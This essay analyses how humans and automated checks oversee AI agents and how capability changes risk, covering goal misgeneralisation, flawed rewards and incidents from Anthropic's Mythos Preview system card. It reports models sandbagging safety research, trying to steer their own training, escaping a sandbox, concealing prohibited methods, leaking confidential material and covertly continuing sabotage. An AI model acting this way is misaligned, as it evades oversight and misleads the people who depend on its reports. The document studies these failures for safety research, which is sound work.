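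The first objection is the most serious. A tool that helps people deal with faults should not make them worse at this while it works. But plant faults that occur while the tool is working may be much more common than faults in the tool, so the experiment is still good evidence that automation can reduce total harm. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis included little data from professionals in realistic settings, and call the question open.

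### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, gives the sequence of events, in universal time:

- At about 2:02 the captain left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were in charge.
- At 2:10:05 the speed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections.
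- The co-pilot who was flying made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. The other noticed the deviation late, and the correction was too small.
- The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft had stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift.
- At 2:14:28 the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

There was a standard procedure for losing the speed readings, but the crew of Air France Flight 447 never connected it with what was happening. They did not recognise that they were approaching a stall or, later, that they were in one. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

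Bainbridge's points about taking over from automation fit this accident much better than complacency, which explains little of it. The autopilot failed obviously, as she recommended automatic systems should, so the co-pilots knew almost immediately that they had to fly by hand. But they had only moments to work out what was happening, at night and with false readings. She had suggested that crews could gain time by practising manual responses on a simulator until they became automatic. Many of BEA's 41 recommendations concern pilot training, flight simulators and cockpit design.

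The original fault was temporary. Crews of other A330s and similar A340s had also lost their speed readings in cruise without crashing, so the same failure could do almost no harm or kill 228 people, depending on how well the pilots took over. In that sense the accident supports the lumberjack effect. But better equipment might have prevented the accident without any change in the pilots' skills. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes had weaknesses and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash. European regulators had examined the problem and decided not to make new probes compulsory.

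One accident also cannot show whether automation makes flying more dangerous overall. Flying has become much safer as airliners have become more automated, so if pilots have lost some manual skill, other improvements have more than made up for it.

### How closely people supervise AI agents

Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Users can also turn the permission requests off.

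Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of its coding agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that figure was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent stops. Anthropic thinks users learn to watch the work and step in when necessary, instead of approving every action.

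That interpretation may be too optimistic. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. If their turns are also longer, interrupting 9% of turns could mean fewer interruptions per hour. People who reach 750 sessions probably also differ from those who try the agent a few times. Interruptions do little to prevent sudden damage, because a user can stop a program that is heading in the wrong direction but not a deletion that takes a second. The most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical context or corrections, at 32%, and none of the common reasons was to prevent a dangerous action.

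On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks are not always dangerous, though, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible.

Anthropic also says in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that people tend to give more capable models more freedom. Its usage data support this only indirectly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Their length did not jump when new models came out, so growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed too. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025,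 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have paid less attention, or there may have been less to correct. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give similar users agents of different ability, plant the same errors and count how many the users catch.

Users of stronger models describe having less to supervise. Ethan Mollick, who tested Claude Fable 5 for his newsletter, One Useful Thing, concluded, "I no longer steer; I commission." He asked the model to build a research tool from a 19-page design. It worked for nine and a half hours, and he spent about an hour on the result. He found errors and had them corrected, so checking the finished product was still useful. But on another project, the model made hundreds of small choices that he never saw.

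In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven types of agent action, including destructive commands and access to passwords or other secrets, without a close look. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions this way, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

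Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reviewed most types of action less closely than others did. Wu and colleagues cannot say what caused these patterns. Heavy users may hear about more problems and face more approval requests, although the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers also reported their own habits, and the sample was not representative.

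The worst failures may also be the hardest to spot. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, described different failures to 73 experienced users and asked how severe and how noticeable each would be. The users thought the more severe failures were harder to notice, and those who had experienced a failure rated it more noticeable than those who had not. The study recorded opinions and did not test whether users would notice the failures. If the users are right, an agent's remaining failures become harder to catch as it becomes more reliable, because fewer users have seen one before.

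### A controlled test of human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check, in which a separate classifier judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

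The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits Bainbridge's account of vigilance, because by then the testers had approved a long run of harmless commands. Testers who had clicked through more requests may also have been more careless to begin with.

The automated check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, just 6 more than the automated check alone. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for either problem to explain easily.

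By the formula for undetected failures, replacing the testers with the automated check cuts undetected dangerous commands by a factor of about 7.8 (0.864/0.110). If each command did the same amount of damage, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before there was more harm with the check than with the testers. Anthropic reports a far smaller increase in work, with business customers who use the check completing about 25% more software changes. The margin would be smaller if people also gave the agent more dangerous work.

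Data from real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to work in, and the flagged sessions may not be typical of the rest.

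### Fewer checks or better-placed ones

A user who stops approving every command may have given up supervision or moved it somewhere more useful, and counting approvals doesn't show which. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Another 43% of command-line users had written rules that in practice let the agent run almost anything. Unless those users had other protection, such as an isolated copy of their system, they had given up a check without replacing it. The loss may be small if they would have approved nearly everything anyway.

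A check can work much better at a different point in the task. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Part of this gap may exist because plans need changing more often than commands do, rather than because users review them more carefully. Still, reviewing a plan lets users compare it with what they wanted before any damage is done. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise began overseeing the agent when they configured it and planned the work, and continued while verifying the results.

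People also seem to check more carefully when they have something concrete to look at. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without a close look. Developers often said they would give agents more autonomy if they had clear limits on what the agents could do, a better view of their work and the ability to undo it.

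The agent can do some of the checking itself. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not stop at the right moments. Automated reviewers can handle routine requests, leaving fewer for people. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, says its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that only about 7% of conversations are interrupted as a result.

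Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails also applies to these reviewers. A check that catches 89% of dangerous commands misses about one in nine, and users who see it work every day may stop looking for the rest. It may also make the same mistakes for every customer, whereas careless humans miss different things. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with examples designed to fool it. After Anthropic improved the check, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

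Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Reviewers might pay more attention to a request that appears once a day than to the fiftieth in an afternoon, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on that, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A reviewer probably also needs to know what the command will affect, whether its effects are reversible and why the agent proposed it.

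## Lack of skill and wrong aims in AI systems

An agent may propose a dangerous command because it misjudged what the command would do, or because it understood the effect and was pursuing a goal its user did not want. More skill makes misjudgements rarer, but it also makes an agent more likely to achieve whatever goal it has.

A simple model shows which effect wins. Let k be the probability that an agent succeeds at what it is trying to do, and w the share of tasks on which it is trying to do the wrong thing. A bungled attempt costs u on average, and a successful attempt at the wrong thing costs v. Expected harm per task is

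(1 − k)u + kwv

Raising the chance of competent execution (k) lowers expected harm if wv is less than u, and raises it if wv is greater. If a bungled task does 1 unit of harm (u) and a competently executed task with the wrong aim does 50 (v), the break-even share of tasks with wrong aims (w) is 2%. With wrong aims on 1% of tasks, raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts expected harm from 0.75 to 0.55 units per task. With wrong aims on 5% of tasks, the same improvement raises it from 1.75 to 2.35.

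Capability may also change w and v. A model that understands its users better may have fewer wrong aims, and a model that can do more may do more damage when its aim is wrong.

### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

An agent can learn a wrong aim even if its designers reward exactly the right thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent still acts competently in new conditions but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different goal. By contrast, an agent that lacks the skill for the new conditions stops doing anything sensible.

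In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and going right seems to be easier to learn. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

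Whether such an agent has a goal at all is a matter of interpretation, so Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test. It compares the probability that a goal-seeking agent would take the same path through the game, averaged over many possible goals, with the probability that a program with no goal would take it, averaged over such programs. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and, on average, a higher probability for the goal-seeking agents. They calculated these probabilities for a small grid world, but in CoinRun they inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour. The agent could have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, though further tests favoured "go right" as its goal.

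An agent can score moderately well at a task without aiming to do it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained in the usual way picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely fixed the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A maze game required more variety. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that area until the experimenters had spread the cheese over quite a large region. In all these cases the experimenters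 knew which two goals the agent might confuse, while developers of a general-purpose model have to guess.

Another of the games shows how a means can become an end. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so the agent needed every key to earn the most reward. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

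Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while incompetence leads only to accidents. But accidents can be very costly too. Knight Capital's router had no goal, and it lost more than $460 million. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal skilfully but did no harm, because the game contained nothing it could damage.

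### Flawed rewards and stronger agents

Designers can also reward the wrong thing. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested how this affects agents of increasing capacity, using nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. Some rewards gave the wrong weight to things the designers wanted, such as short commutes and gentle acceleration. Others used the wrong measure for the right concept or covered too small an area. The experimenters trained agents on each flawed reward and then scored them on the true one.

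The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly as its capacity grew. For example, the designers of a traffic controller might want short journeys but reward it for the average speed of cars on a motorway. A weak controller smooths the flow, which raises speeds and shortens journeys. A stronger one might discover that speeds rise further if it never lets cars join from the slip road, and the designers could not predict this from the weak controller's good record.

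The experimenters chose these rewards for their flaws, so the results can't show how often real rewards go wrong in this way. But the same mechanism does appear in much more capable recent models. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in which the published answer was wrong. The model knew this but suspected that the answer key would still reward the published answer, and it sometimes gave that answer to get the score. A weaker model might have given the same answer, but only by mistake, because it would not have known that the answer was wrong.

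N8 Programs also mentions GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that covertly underperformed on safety research. Anyone who saw only the poor results would probably have attributed them to a lack of skill.

An ordinary request can go wrong in a similar way. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, imagine asking an agent to book a flight that turns out to be full. The agent might break into the airline's database and force a reservation, but one with no hacking skill would have to report that there were no seats. In the formula, v is zero for the weak agent and large for the strong one.

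Schneier and Raghavan also give a real but harmless example. The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. It found the bug, but on the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server, none of which he had asked for. They propose a benchmark for this kind of behaviour that would weight each failure by its harm and judge agents on their worst behaviour. The benchmark would also have to measure whether agents finish the job, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.

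### Do more capable models understand people better?

Greater capability could also make wrong aims rarer. A model that understands what people mean by "book me a flight" should also understand that they don't want it to break into a database. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues this partly from the author's experience with Claude, which seems to understand harmlessness and respect for the law, and to answer tricky ethical dilemmas much as a trustworthy person would. It also cites research in which models that had learned to follow instructions in one narrow area also followed them elsewhere.

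*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* adds that nobody has caught a model scheming to take over the world, even though current models aren't clever enough to keep such a plan out of their written reasoning. The strength of that argument depends on how accurately the written reasoning reflects what drives a model.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) worries about future models but calls most current ones pretty well aligned. Given the choice, evhub would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a median human would want.

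Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. N8 Programs describes "sparks of scheming" in several recent models. Fable 5.2 tried to steer its own training to preserve its values. GLM-5.3 reasoned about how its behaviour would affect its training, and chose to behave well because "dishonest hacks could poison training data". These motives are much closer to what developers want than those of a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns the world into paperclips. But a model that tries to influence its own training is still doing something its developers did not ask for, and they rely on that training to correct it.

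A model can also recognise that a task may do harm and still carry it out. Ma and colleagues tested eight models on disguised harmful tasks and asked each model beforehand whether a task might do harm. Across models, the estimated probability of harm was over 99%, yet Qwen3-32B refused only 16% of the tasks. Most of the models could recognise harm far more reliably than they avoided it, though the question may have prompted them to look for harm that they weren't thinking about while they worked.

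### The "hot mess" study

A steady wrong aim should produce the same kind of failure again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to test whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" that pursues nothing in particular. They borrowed a standard division from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Error incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

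Suppose two models each fail exactly one of a programming task's four tests on every attempt, so both have an error of ¼. The first always fails the same test, so all of its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The second fails a random test each time, so it passes each test 75% of the time. Its bias² is 0.25² = 0.0625, its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and its incoherence is 0.1875/0.25, or 75%.

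For multiple-choice questions, the main measure uses the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. It compares them using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Bias² is the divergence between the right answer and the model's average distribution. Variance is the average divergence between that average distribution and the distributions from individual attempts. Two other measures gave similar results.

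The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. They also trained their own small models and used an earlier survey.

| Test | Task | How incoherence changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Hard science questions | Rose with longer reasoning |
| MMLU | General knowledge questions | Fell with model size on easy questions, stayed level or rose on the hardest |
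| SWE-bench | Fixing reported problems in real software | Rose with the number of actions |
| Model-written evaluations | Questions about advanced AI risks | Rose with longer reasoning |
| Artificial optimiser | Copying a method that moves step by step towards a minimum | Rose with the number of steps and with model size |
| Survey | People ranking AI models, humans, other living things and organisations | Those judged more intelligent were judged less coherent |

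The link between length and incoherence is the most robust result. Questions that take longer are usually harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. Telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller.

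The results for model size come mainly from Qwen3, whose largest version in the study had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest ones. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. In the optimiser experiment, larger models also learned what to aim for faster than they learned to reach it reliably. The survey measured only people's opinions.

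Incoherence partly depends on how rare a failure is. If a model passes a single test with probability π, its error is 1 − π, its bias² is (1 − π)² and its variance is π(1 − π), so its incoherence is π. A model that fails the test one time in a hundred is therefore 99% incoherent, whatever it does when it fails. This cannot explain the difference between long and short attempts, where accuracy was about the same. But it means that a model's rare failures will nearly always count as incoherent, even if they are deliberate.

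### Less directed or less severe?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to have. Such accidents can be severe even though they aren't directed at any goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Random errors do less damage when they can cancel out. If 10,000 agents each get a bill wrong by a random amount, typically $10 too high or too low, the total will typically be off by about $1,000, because the total of random errors grows with the square root of their number. If every agent overcharges by $10, the total is off by $100,000. But deleted databases don't cancel out, so if each agent has a one in a thousand chance of deleting one, about ten will be lost whether the agents delete them at random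 or for a reason.

Repeating a task and averaging the answers also reduces random errors. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. But averaging cannot undo an action that has already done irreversible damage. Consistent faults are easier to find in testing because they show up on every attempt, while a random fault may not appear until a million customers have used the system.

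A wrong aim is worse than distraction in other ways. An agent with a wrong aim may try another route when someone blocks the first, and it will use new skills to pursue that aim as it gains them. An agent that has drifted into writing poetry won't try to return to it after being interrupted. But the study measured consistency between attempts, so an agent that pursued a different wrong goal each time would look incoherent even if it pursued each one with great skill.

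The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that their training rewards were not seriously flawed. They split bias into how far a model departs from its training goal and how far that goal departs from what developers intended. Greater capability should reduce variance and the first kind of bias, so they worry that flawed training goals would come to cause most of the error. That would produce the competent wrong behaviour that the study found little of. The experiments date from summer 2025, and today's agents are far more capable and work on much longer tasks.

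### Capability as a magnifier

Ma and colleagues argue that capability magnifies whatever safety or danger a model already has. They base this on a comparison of two versions of the same large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the two most capable of the eight models they tested. The Thinking version was trained to reason at length before it answers. They scored severity as the share of a task's harmful steps that the agent carried out. They ran each task both with the agent choosing its own tools and with the agent given the right tool for each step.

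| Model | Refused when choosing its own tools | Refused when given the tools | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74% | 94% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27% | 70% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 40% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 91% | 0.14 |

Ma and colleagues consider the Thinking model the most dangerous kind of agent because it can carry out complex harmful plans and often fails to refuse them. They suggest that training it to plan may have damaged its safety training. The contrast shows that two models of similar ability can differ greatly in safety.

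These results don't show magnification. If the scores include refused tasks, dividing by the share of tasks not refused gives about 0.95 for the Thinking model, almost the same as for the other two Qwen models. The small, unsafe Qwen3-32B also had a slightly worse overall score than the large, unsafe model, whereas magnification would make the large model's score worse. However, the score may be unable to detect magnification, because each task has a fixed list of harmful steps and an agent that could do something much worse would get no extra points.

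GPT-5 did less harm partly because it often stopped partway through a task. About three-quarters of its refusals came after it had started work, compared with 3% for the Instruct model. Noticing trouble and stopping is a capability, and here it made failures less severe.

Ma and colleagues also describe a "Complexity Paradox", in which agents seem safer on harder tasks only because they fail to plan them, and this failure looks like a refusal. If so, more capable agents would lose this accidental protection. But all eight agents refused more often when they received the right tools, which made planning easier. Seeing the tool for each step may have made the harm more obvious. Or planning may have drawn the agents' attention away from safety, in which case agents that plan more easily might refuse more.

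### Models that are aligned almost all the time

The most extreme version of the problem is a model whose wrong aims are very rare but could be catastrophic. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, published an exchange among AI safety researchers on this question. "X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. RohanS put forward three claims:

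1. Current AIs try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs they will meet in practice. RohanS gave this about 90%.
2. This will remain true up to early superintelligence. RohanS gave this about 80% if the first claim is true, which makes about 72% for both.
3. Even if people only ever build such AIs, misbehaviour on the few remaining inputs creates an existential risk of more than 10%. RohanS believed this, but saw a 20% chance of abandoning it within six months.

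Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the third claim. He thought most of the risk came from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, but that AIs which rarely have such goals could make that outcome considerably more likely. For instance, a model that is nearly always well behaved might lapse while helping to train its successor, and the successor might then have wrong goals all the time.

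Cotton-Barratt framed the disagreement as whether these rare lapses more than double the risk. If they multiply the risk by m, the risk without them would be 1/m of the current risk, so they account for 1 − 1/m of it. That share is more than half only if m is greater than 2. He guessed that m isn't greater than 2, but said he was not confident.

Others expect consistent wrong goals to be the norm. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. If this view is right, the second claim is false and the question of rare lapses hardly matters.

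If the second claim is true, the amount of harm depends heavily on which inputs make the model misbehave. A model that misbehaves on one input in a million and receives a billion inputs a day will misbehave a thousand times a day. If those inputs are scattered among recipes and homework, most of the lapses will do little harm, and well-behaved copies of the model could help catch the rest. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) is more concerned with "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI could actually succeed in going rogue. These may be a tiny share of all inputs, and a model could misbehave on them while behaving perfectly on all the others.

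The same distinction can be reassuring. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that an AI with quite alien motives can still be safe if it follows instructions on the inputs that matter. But testers can't safely give a powerful model a real opportunity to take over, so they have to rely on fake opportunities, which the model may recognise, or on its behaviour in safer situations.

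Daniel Kokotajlo asked in reply to RohanS whether the first claim would also be true of human slaves. People who can't safely resist may obey on nearly every task, and their obedience is poor evidence of what they would do given a real chance to escape.

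## Claude Mythos Preview: best aligned and riskiest

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners who maintain important software. It withheld the model from general release mainly because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic called it both the company's best-aligned model and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a model can misbehave less often and still do more harm in total.

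### The mountain guide and the three routes

Anthropic explains this by comparing two mountain guides. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to the most dangerous and remote parts of those climbs.

The extra danger comes from the harder climbs rather than the guide, just as a stronger agent's extra danger comes from the harder tasks it gets. Clients who care only about safety should hire the seasoned guide for an easy climb.

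Anthropic lists three ways in which greater capability raises the risk from a model:

1. A misdirected action can do more harm, whether it comes from a wrong aim or from a dangerous misunderstanding of a request. Skill at hacking makes this worse.
2. The model often chooses methods that an average user would find less intuitive, so a casual look at its work reveals less.
3. People can get more out of the model by giving it more autonomy and more powerful tools, so they have a reason to watch it less closely.

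Harder tasks make failures more severe. Weaker oversight and more powerful tools mean that people catch a smaller share of failures in time, and more powerful tools also make failures more severe. The guide analogy illustrates harder tasks better than weaker oversight, because clients rarely supervise either kind of guide.

In Anthropic's tests, behaviours related to deception fell by more than half from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to Claude Mythos Preview. Looser oversight could cancel an improvement of that size, because fewer of the remaining failures would be caught.

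There is some evidence for the second and third routes. Before Anthropic's staff began using the model widely, testers found that an early version sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs in difficult mathematics. Anthropic says the model's competence made this harder to detect, but not impossible. Staff then used the model more broadly than earlier ones, often giving it more access and interacting with it less, much as operators supervise a machine less closely when it rarely fails.

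### How often the model misbehaved

One test put each model partway through a task that was hard to finish without side effects, under time pressure and with no human to ask. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of cases and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for instance because it gave up without looking for a safe alternative. Both rates were lower than those of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview.

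In another test, Anthropic took real internal coding sessions in which Opus 4.6 or some version of Mythos Preview had acted destructively, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and let both models continue from there. Mythos Preview acted destructively less often, even in sessions where a version of Mythos Preview had originally gone wrong. The size of the gap depended heavily on which model the sessions came from. Anthropic had adjusted Mythos Preview's training with such incidents in mind, so its good results here may not carry over to new situations. Both models repeated the destructive behaviour less than half the time, which suggests that chance played a part in the original failures.

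Monitoring of training and internal use gave much lower rates for other kinds of misbehaviour:

| Behaviour | Rate | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Raising its own level of access during training | About 0.2% of training episodes | In training |
| Trying to get round network restrictions during training | About 0.05% of training episodes (0.01% successfully) | In training |
| Trying to get round restrictions in internal use | Under 0.01% of completions | Earlier versions and, less often, the final one |
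| Hiding a rule violation | Under 0.001% of interactions | Earlier versions only |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.0002% of completions | Earlier versions only |
| Putting confidential material on externally accessible web pages | Under 0.0002% of completions | Earlier versions and the final one |

A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can involve hundreds. The rates per completion therefore understate how often a whole task goes wrong, and they can't be compared with the rates per training episode. Even a rate of 0.0002% would mean 200 cases in 100 million completions.

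*Claude Mythos*, thezvi's outside reading of the same document, concludes that the model does all the overeager things earlier models did, only less often. However, Anthropic's readings of the model's internal activity suggested that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, it privately considered whether it was being tested. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, those tests underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use.

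External testers also gave models a record of work in which an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research, to see whether the models would continue it. An early version of Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning did not match its output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. If the 65% applies to the early version, it covertly continued the sabotage in about 8% of tests, roughly fifty times as often as Opus 4.6. The testers never saw Mythos Preview begin such sabotage unprompted, but if it did, it might be more likely than its predecessors to continue and hide it.

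### The incidents and the versions behind them

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all of them, and all of the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. Besides the researcher's request that ended other users' evaluations, they included these:

- In a test, a simulated user told the model to try to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.
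- The model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a method its instructions prohibited. It did not report this. It worked out an answer of its own, and reasoned that it should make sure the answer was not too accurate.
- While preparing some code for a member of staff, the model published internal technical material on a public website, against that person's wishes.

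Anthropic is fairly confident that in all these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. At least some of the cases were more than honest mistakes. When researchers examined the model's internal activity during the cover-ups, they found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion.

Anthropic tested the first usable version for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely from 24 February. The test missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, in monitored use. Few people took part, the simulated sessions were too short, and the time limit encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them.

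The evidence for the two parts of Anthropic's claim therefore comes partly from different versions of the model. The 0.3% rate of destructive actions is for the current version, while the worst incidents came from earlier ones. Anthropic says that even the earlier versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, and if so, the comparison between the two models still holds. But in the same document, Anthropic attributes part of the rise in incidents to "incrementally worse behavior" in earlier versions, and it is unclear whether this means worse than Opus 4.6 or worse than the final model.

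The final version's better record is also short. Anthropic published the system card only six weeks after wide internal use began, and the final version was in use for only part of that time. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake, and Anthropic advised partners not to use it where such shortcuts could do harm that is hard to reverse.

### Are the consequences really more dramatic?

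Anthropic says the model's rare reckless actions tend to have "more dramatic unwanted consequences" than those of less capable models. Anthropic measured how often such actions happened but gave no scale for their severity, so the evidence for higher severity is mostly the list of incidents.

A weaker model with the same access could have done some of the damage on that list. Capability clearly mattered for breaking out of a secured computer, which takes unusual skill, but a much weaker model could publish a file or end too many jobs if it had permission to. Replit's coding assistant, an older and weaker agent, deleted a live database, which is arguably worse than anything Anthropic describes.

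Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, came closer to a fair comparison by giving different models the same task. In its simulation, agents run competing vending-machine businesses and are told that only the most profitable will stay in operation. An earlier version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did nothing like this. This suggests that a more capable model can do more harm with the same access, though that version of Mythos Preview may simply have been more aggressive.

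The worst incident can become more dramatic even if the average one does not. Anthropic attributes the rise in incidents mainly to wider use. If staff use a new model ten times as much as the old one, and it misbehaves half as often per task, there will be five times as many incidents, say 30 instead of 6. If one incident in a hundred is severe, the chance of at least one severe incident rises from 6% to 26%. Monitoring had also improved since Opus 4.6, so Anthropic may have noticed incidents it would previously have missed.

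Anthropic could test the claim about severity directly by asking people to estimate the damage from each incident, for example in hours of lost work, without telling them which model caused it. It could then compare incidents in which the models had similar access.

Mythos Preview could also be the riskiest model because people use it more, even if its typical failure is no worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* briefly explains that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. That is only the first of the three routes, and Anthropic, in its own account of the model's incidents, gives more weight to how widely people used it.

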